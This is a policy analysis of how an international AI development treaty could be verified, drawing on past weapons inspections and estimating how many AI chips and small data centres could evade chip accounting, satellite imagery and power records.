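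Chemical and biological weapons were harder to account for. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had left, with no inspectors present and few records, to hide how much it had owned. When it later admitted this, it could not show how much it had destroyed.

Suppose a state made 1,000 chemical shells, used 600 in a war and says it blew up the other 400 in a pit. Inspectors dig up the pit and find fragments of about 250. The state may have hidden the other 150, or they may have burned or rusted away, or a clerk may have miscounted the shells used in the war. Inspectors can calculate the maximum number of shells that could remain, but not how many do. They will report 150 shells as unaccounted for, and a suspicious government will conclude that the state is hiding them. Even a truthful state could not disprove this, because it would have to produce shells it no longer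 has.

The nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake. They feared that the Security Council would end the inspections early, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and buildings before anyone had fully examined them. When the inspectors later asked Iraqi officials about this equipment, the officials sometimes replied that the inspectors should know what they had destroyed.

Inspectors left in 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and returned in late 2002. By then, according to Kelley, Iraq was cooperating as fully as it could in the hope of avoiding a war. The nuclear team found no revived programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search that followed, found no stockpiles of banned weapons, apart from some chemical shells from before 1991, and confirmed nearly all of the nuclear team's findings.

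Iraq's earlier lies explain much of the disbelief. Kelley also blames governments that did not want the case closed. He says the United States pressed his team in 2003 to declare publicly that some issues were unsettled, and chose minor ones that would probably never be resolved. Rumours of weapons factories under the president's palaces and uranium buried in unnamed graveyards kept coming back, since nobody could search every graveyard. The inspectors had also damaged Iraq's credibility when contamination at the IAEA produced false positives in environmental samples and led to false accusations.

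Kelley rejects the common explanation that Saddam Hussein deliberately left some doubt about his weapons to deter his enemies. His reason is that Iraqi officials stated plainly that all nuclear work had stopped after 1991 and offered every help in proving it. This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, the subject he worked on, but weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where Iraq could make the same claim but had much less evidence to support it.

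A state that gives up AI work could easily be left with no way to prove it to inspectors. It might scrap 5,000 old chips without keeping receipts, or delete a banned model as soon as it signs an agreement. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. South Africa broke this rule and was still believed, but it had destroyed mainly papers and weapon parts and had kept the uranium, which inspectors could measure. Iraq had nothing similar left from the chemical agents it destroyed. Deleted weights also leave nothing to measure, so a hasty deletion is more like Iraq's case than South Africa's.

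### Syria

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later to avoid American air strikes. According to AP (2026), it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. By mid-2014 an international operation had removed the declared chemicals, about 1,300 tonnes, from the country.

OPCW inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration did not match their samples or what they saw at the sites. Syria repeatedly amended it, often after inspectors confronted officials with new evidence, but gaps remained. Chemical attacks also continued, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. The OPCW came to suspect about 100 further sites. It had issued 150 monthly reports on the case by March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

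President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy whatever was left of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Within about a year, inspectors had visited 23 suspected sites, interviewed at least nine witnesses and collected more than 6,000 documents and over 30 samples, according to Syria's envoy, as Ammon News reported. The OPCW also re-established a continuous presence in the country (Global Issues, *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*, 2026).

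The first big find came in May 2026, when the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. Syria's mission to the OPCW listed 54 bombs of a type Assad's forces had used in 2017, 25 rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and ingredients for sarin. It also said the authorities were holding 18 people linked to the programme, including senior officers and former weapons scientists. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first work of this kind since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November they identified equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons. Syria says it has now given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat).

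The detailed counts come from a government that wants its rights back and has a motive to expose its predecessor. Russia, which had backed Assad, questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). But OPCW inspectors had visited the sites, so the evidence for the find does not come only from the new government.

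For more than twelve years, inspectors had good grounds for calling the declaration incomplete but could not find the missing weapons. Even with a new government that wanted to help, they needed another 17 months to make the first big find. A new government may not know where the old one hid things, and may have to find the records and the people who know.

### The Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that took formal charge of the treaty. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

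The Soviet Union declared none of its biological weapons work. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Other governments suspected a weapons programme but did not know its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts toured four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment ill-suited to peaceful work, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

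In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s after a few rounds. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. More than thirty years later, the American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this, and neither side can settle the matter with evidence that outsiders could check.

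Of the five, Biopreparat most resembles a covert AI research programme. Its laboratories had legitimate uses, its main asset was what its scientists knew, and staff could regrow a destroyed stock of germs from a single vial, much as a hidden copy can restore a deleted model. Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what the people inside were working on.

### What separated success from failure

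| State | Did the government want to be believed? | Records | Access to staff | Time until others were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes, for the uranium from 1991 and the weapons from 1993 | Good for uranium, poor for weapons | Open | About six months for the main picture, until 2010 for the formal conclusion |
| Libya | Yes, until sanctions ended | Bomb drawings handed over, state papers withheld | Open, through the agency under inspection | Months, though too soon for chemical weapons |
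| Iraq | Partly from 1995, strongly in 2002–03 | Many for nuclear work, few for the destruction of 1991 | At first hostile, then a defector and many interviews | Not before the invasion |
| Syria | Only after December 2024 | Over 100,000 pages by late 2026, by Syria's count | Some witnesses after December 2024 | Still incomplete |
| Soviet Union and Russia | Briefly, around 1992 | Mostly closed | Mainly defectors | Never |

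Inspections worked in South Africa and, for nuclear weapons, in Libya, where the governments had truly changed their minds. But both had strong reasons of their own to stop. South Africa was about to hand power to its black majority and had little further use for its bombs, and Libya's nuclear programme was failing. These successes are weaker evidence for the inspection methods than they seem, because clearing an honest state does not show that inspectors would have caught a dishonest one.

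Iraq is a better test of the methods, because inspectors uncovered most of its nuclear programme between 1991 and 1995 against its government's wishes. They could do so because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept almost any demand, and because foreign intelligence agencies guided them. Inspectors can therefore succeed without a change of political will. Such a change also does not guarantee that a state will be believed. In 2003 Iraq's government was cooperating and its denial was true, but the countries that mattered most did not accept it.

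Records explain more of the difference between South Africa and Iraq. South Africa's uranium accounts let outsiders test its claim, whereas Iraq could offer little besides its word about what it had destroyed in 1991. Insiders mattered most where a government was still hiding things. Defectors revealed Biopreparat, and a defection led Iraq to release more of its files. Time alone seems less important. Syria had more than eleven years under Assad to correct its declaration, but inspectors did not become more confident in it.

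Five cases cannot prove any of this. The Libyan shells and the Syrian bombs also came to light only after rebels had overthrown the governments that hid them. If Gaddafi and Assad had stayed in power, both declarations might still seem more complete than they were. In South Africa, Libya, Iraq and Syria, a new government or an occupying army could later check the old government's claims, and in two of the four it found usable weapons that the old government had concealed. Nobody knows how common such concealment is among governments that never fell.

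The same reasoning strengthens the case that South Africa gave up all its bombs. The African National Congress, which took power in 1994, had no reason to protect the apartheid government's secrets and has not revealed any hidden bombs. This may be better evidence than anything the inspectors found, but no treaty can arrange for a change of government.

The United States and China would probably join an AI treaty with their governments and secret services intact, and neither would accept the terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq. Their position would be closest to that of Russia in 1992, a great power that promised to stop but kept its military sites closed. They could, however, copy South Africa's record-keeping. A treaty could require every party to preserve chip deliveries, electricity bills, computer logs and staff lists from the day it signs, and to delete or scrap nothing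 until inspectors have seen it. Computer logs are easier to alter than paper ledgers from the 1970s, so inspectors would need to compare the logs with records held by others, such as power companies and chip suppliers.

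## Could a state's first declaration be checked against the world's chip records?

The companies that make and sell AI chips hold the best outside records for testing a baseline declaration. A check against these records could probably account for well over 90% of the world's AI chips, but the stricter treaty proposals require a much higher share.

### What a state would have to list

The register in the MIRI draft covers the chips a state has now. To compare it with outside records, inspectors would also need to know where the chips came from and what happened to those the state no longer has. A full declaration would give the model, serial number, seller, purchase date and location of every chip, including any in warehouses, in transit or out of order. It would also list exported and scrapped chips, and the owner, power supply and main users of each data centre.

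The declaration also needs separate lists of models and projects. If a state gives the date, place and size of each large training run, inspectors can work out whether the declared chips could have done the declared work. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot have come from a site that could perform only 10^24 FLOP in the time available, so such a mismatch would point to undeclared chips.

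Rented computing is easy to overlook. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a Chinese start-up rented the computing power. Only Indonesia would declare these chips, although a Chinese company uses them. Each party should therefore also declare the computing power its companies and agencies rent abroad.

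### The chip balance

Chip inspectors could draw up the same kind of balance for a whole country as nuclear inspectors do for a plant:

*Chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared*

Take an invented country for which inspectors have the following estimates:

| Term | H100-equivalents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Imported | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
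| Exported | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Scrapped | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Declared | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Unaccounted for | 50,000 | 71,000 |

The declared figure has no error because inspectors have counted the chips. If the other errors are independent, the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 71,000. Poor estimates could easily produce the gap of 50,000 even if the state is honest. If inspectors accept the 5% false-alarm rate from the plutonium example, they have a 95% chance of noticing a hidden stock only if it is at least 3.3 times the error, or about 234,000 H100-equivalents.

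Serial numbers would make this check much more accurate. If manufacturers listed every chip and sellers recorded every buyer, the errors in the production and trade figures would almost disappear, and inspectors could see which chips were missing and who last had them. The main remaining error would be in the number of chips scrapped. With an error of 30,000 in that figure alone, a state could still hide nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

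The scrapping figure also comes from the state itself, which could claim to have shredded chips that it moved to a bunker. Nobody seems to have good data on how long AI chips last, so inspectors would struggle to call such a claim implausible. Once the treaty is in force, they could accept only destruction they had watched, which would spare an honest state the trouble Iraq had after 1991 in proving it had destroyed weapons. For older scrap, they would have to rely on recyclers' receipts and manufacturers' records of returned chips.

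### Why anyone can count the chips

Advanced AI chips are very hard to make in secret. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Parties would normally refuse to send chips or chip-making equipment outside the system, and would halt production at any factory if inspectors could not track its output.

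Inspectors could also check a factory's production figures against shipments from the several companies that supply its parts. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers have shipped eight million stacks for it, enough for one million chips. If the factory reports only 800,000 finished chips, it has to explain what happened to the memory for the other 200,000. Inspectors could also install cameras and count parts at successive stages, including the defective ones that workers are supposed to destroy.

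After delivery, a chip could help confirm its rough location by using a secret key to answer signals from servers in known locations. The time the answer takes limits how far the chip can be from each server. But an owner who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt chip production altogether in the worst case. That would also cut off chips for permitted uses. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and commercial objections and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Each government would rely partly on sales records from companies that the other could pressure, since Nvidia is American and its main Chinese competitor is Huawei. Records would be harder to falsify consistently if they came from several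 companies in different countries.

### How much public records already explain

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has attempted a partial version of this accounting without treaty powers. It estimates chip sales from company earnings statements, analysts' figures and media reports, then assigns the chips to owners using sellers' disclosures and reports of large purchases.

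In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's figures to set a rough limit on how many chips a state could hide. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

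The numbers given as chips are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, because Epoch infers ownership mostly from purchases and a known owner may have quietly passed the chips on. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the stock, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogued more than 500 large systems from public data, estimates that it captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. A treaty would improve on these estimates by giving inspectors the sellers' customer lists.

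### Smuggled chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provides a small real example of a chip balance. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 needs explaining, but it doesn't establish where the chips went. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted to China.

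The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have sent large numbers there anyway. Epoch estimated the total through 2025 from both the export and the receiving side. On the export side, it added up public allegations of smuggling, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

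On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave about 700,000. Its combined median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch puts a 90% chance on the true figure lying between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that outsiders have detected, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%. Before any discount for false allegations, the 300,000 known cases would imply a total of 375,000 if outsiders had detected 80%, and three million if they had detected 10%.

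Two earlier estimates are fairly close to Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk projected a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

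Smuggling also distorts the balance. If chips are smuggled from Malaysia to China, the shortfall appears in Malaysia's accounts. If China then declares them honestly, it will have more chips than its recorded production and imports can explain. That surplus could offset an equal number of undeclared chips elsewhere in the country. Inspectors would catch this by comparing serial numbers, but could miss it if they compared only totals.

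Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use rather than in a secret state programme. Selling them is not illegal within China, so their owners might well declare them if the treaty protected both owners and suppliers from punishment.

### China's own chips and other gaps

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's and TSMC's current sales records would therefore miss much of what China is adding to its stock. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a new American export rule could allow up to a million chips into China, mostly Nvidia's H200, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture itself that year. This implies domestic production equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s, so a 20% error would be equivalent to 50,000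 H200s a year. For a more accurate estimate, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, or reliable figures for the foreign memory and equipment those factories use.

Chips sold years before the treaty are also hard to trace. Owners may have resold them several times, and small dealers have had little reason to record serial numbers. A government that expects a treaty can also buy such chips in advance, through companies with no obvious link to it.

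The count also omits gaming graphics cards, which can do AI work too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis but say that better methods for training over slow connections would make them more useful for a violation. If a gaming card did a tenth of an H100's work, a thousand cards would equal 100 H100s, though with slower links between them. A state could buy a thousand cards without attracting attention, but buying and modifying a million would be much harder.

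### How much would stay hidden?

One member of the MIRI team that wrote the draft agreement guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, though he stresses that nobody knows. That is about 0.05% to 2.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. He expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The countries would find most of these in giant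 data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

If 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents went undetected, about 300,000 would remain hidden. But this number depends heavily on which chips the percentage covers. Astral Codex Ten applies it to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another. Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and 1.5% of that would be only about 17,000.

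Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% range assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a member of the project replies that this is before accounting for detection. The number is so large because the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029. Even if inspectors keep tracking 98.5% of the total, the hidden 1.5% amounts to more chips as the total grows.

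All these figures are judgements, and the project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects. Epoch's smuggling estimate is better grounded in real cases, and it suggests that 98.5% is optimistic for the present stock. If 660,000 H100-equivalents have already entered China illegally, inspectors would have to find more than half of them to reduce the hidden total to 300,000, even if they had found every other chip.

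### What could a hidden stock train?

The amount of training a stock of chips can do in a year is:

*FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds in a year*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, in a year, and 100,000 could do about 1.2 × 10^27. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, both totals would be two and a half times as large.

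The table compares these stocks with the proposed bans. Its last column gives the share of 20.2 million H100-equivalents that inspectors would have to track to prevent one owner from reaching the limit within a year.

| Training run banned above (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time for 100,000 | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Share to be tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
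| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours | 80 | 99.9996% |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days | 800 | 99.996% |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months | 80,000 | 99.6% |

These times assume that the hidden chips form one well-connected cluster. Training would be slower if the owner had to scatter them among small sites. Even so, the lowest guess of 10,000 hidden chips is far too many for a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and 300,000 chips could pass the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in a little over three months. Records alone could support that highest limit only if inspectors tracked more of the stock than Plan A assumes. The same arithmetic supports the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

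Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could train about 30 models that each required as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. A stock of 100,000 would be roughly comparable to one of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2025, which had more than 100,000 chips according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

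Without a treaty, the owner of a fixed stock of chips would soon fall behind, because the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A treaty that limited everyone else to 10^24 FLOP per model would remove this disadvantage. Within a year, the owner of 10,000 hidden chips could then train a single model with over a hundred times the legal maximum.

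The AI Futures Project is less worried about such a stock. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that with 1.5% of its compute hidden, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion on those hidden chips alone, meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. It argues that progress depends mainly on compute, so a small project moves slowly unless it can copy better algorithms from elsewhere. Its plan therefore restricts algorithmic progress and lets the monitored stock of chips grow. The MIRI draft has a much smaller margin for error because it aims to prevent training runs that 80 hidden chips could finish in a year.

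## Could a hidden data centre be found?

Chips missing from the records must still be housed somewhere, and training a model on them uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Outsiders could probably find a large undeclared site if nobody had tried seriously to hide it. But several proposed treaties would ban training runs that could be completed at a small site, and small sites look much like ordinary buildings.

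### What gives a data centre away

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Nearly all of this turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove day and night. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute surveys data centres from public sources, lists three outdoor features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. These are cooling units with fans on top, placed on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a nearby substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

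The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site. Epoch's analysts identify the type of unit, count and measure the fans, and then estimate:

*Power for the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. It estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch had less direct figures for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures, but it had partly tuned the model on the same data.

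The method fails when analysts misread the cooling equipment or cannot easily see it. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Construction is also hard to miss. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Over that time, satellites can photograph the cleared land, the foundations and the steel frame. Satellite image companies keep archives, so inspectors could see a site as it was years before the treaty. A picture taken before the roof went on may show how many rows of computers the builders planned. But smaller data centres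 can fit into existing buildings, so archived images would show much less about them.

### What each method can see

Satellites are the most useful of a state's national technical means for finding a hidden data centre, because the state can use them without permission from the country below. Free images with a resolution of ten metres can show land clearing. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to recognise the main features of a data centre, and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images between roughly $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but picking out the right buildings in the images would be much harder.

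An ordinary photograph shows what someone has built but rarely whether it is running. Thermal cameras could help because they record heat. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to show useful detail, but leaves the testing to future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal pictures from drones occasionally to work out when a site has started up. Thermal images might be most useful at sites that a state says it has switched off, since an idle hall should be cold.

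Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across. However, a state can close its airspace, and the states most able to run a large covert programme are also well able to keep aircraft out.

Electricity records can also help to identify a data centre, because its power use hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far more by day. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Outsiders would also need the utilities to cooperate, and these may answer to the government under suspicion. The records cover only power from the grid.

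Koopmanschap and Barten expect less from signals intelligence, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they could help confirm a suspicion about a particular site but could not be used to search a country.

### Why small sites disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten compared four sizes of facility. The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody is deliberately hiding.

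| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | Satellites | Aircraft | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail | Fail |

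The drop below 10 MW comes mainly from cooling. Tall cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW and are normally found at very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd.

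A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a shipping container, with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Satellite and aerial photographs would then show nothing unusual at any resolution.

Smaller data centres also have more electricity customers similar to them. A 2023 estimate used by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. At 0.1 MW, a data centre would use about as much electricity as millions of other American businesses each do.

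The power figures assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, but the actual amount depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A covert site with Huawei's chips would therefore use more power, and be easier to notice, than one with the same computing capacity and newer American chips.

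*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computing per watt was improving about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 1 MW site could do the work of today's 10 MW site in about five years. A treaty that reliably tracked new chips would keep hidden sites from making this gain, because they would have only old chips.

The importance of the 10 MW limit depends on what the treaty bans. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 80 MW at a single site, well within the range where satellites should help. But 10^25 FLOP would take only 800, and 10^24 only 80, and either number would fit in a site of less than 1 MW. Verification of the MIRI draft can't rely on satellites to find violations that small.

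### How good is the evidence?

The 10 MW figure rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built an image classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite picture shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, since a classifier that recognised half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier may begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish.

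Epoch's survey is much larger but was not designed to test detection. It began with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 30% and 79%.

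The low early figure therefore reflects where Epoch had looked more than what anyone could find. But the higher one is weak evidence that hidden sites could be found, because the researchers mostly learn of a data centre from news, company announcements, social media or existing databases, and only then look for it in satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. Satellite pictures seem to work well once someone has narrowed the search to a county or a business park.

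The survey is also biased towards large sites. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, averaging about 157 MW for the computers alone, and Epoch AI warns that it may never hear of some obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW. Most of the sites covered are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Epoch can also estimate the size of a Chinese data centre partly from satellite images, as it did for the Huawei site, but that site was not secret.

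The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with public claims about two sites, one of which was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and in August the steel was at best nearly done. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images let outsiders test the claim without visiting.

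The other site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, run by Musk's company xAI. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside observers had caught a breach and then checked that it had ended. But someone had chartered the aeroplane to photograph a known address, and such a flight would be impossible in closed airspace.

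The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. This seems to conflict with Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW. The findings probably differ because recognising a data centre in a given picture is much easier than searching a whole country, where even a low error rate would flag many innocent buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's suggestion to use satellites as a first filter seems reasonable, but their 10 MW limit looks optimistic for a nationwide search with commercial images.

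### What changes when a state tries to hide it

Clymer, Epoch and the Federation of American Scientists studied data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them from a treaty inspector. Nobody has published a realistic test in which a government tries to defeat the search.

Koopmanschap and Barten rate detection methods much lower when a data centre is concealed. They expect satellites, aircraft and power records each to work only partly against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and to fail at 10,000 and below. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. These ratings are judgements, and they describe the range of possibilities under concealment as very uncertain.

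Teague (2026) noted in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres are, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training requires.

Combining detection methods should help, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent of each other, which is reasonable for ordinary data centres but less so for concealed ones. A government careful enough to defeat one method has probably thought about the others, so all the methods could fail at the same site.

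Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), also expect well-hidden sites to be difficult to find in aerial and satellite images, and think the images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect places. They add that a large data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and that suppliers' documents could provide leads by showing where these went. They also suggest checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

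### Many small sites instead of one

A state may not need a large building, because distributed training allows several data centres to work on the same model. Each site typically trains its own copy on part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies synchronised. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, but it had very fast links between them. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, which lets the sites use slower connections.

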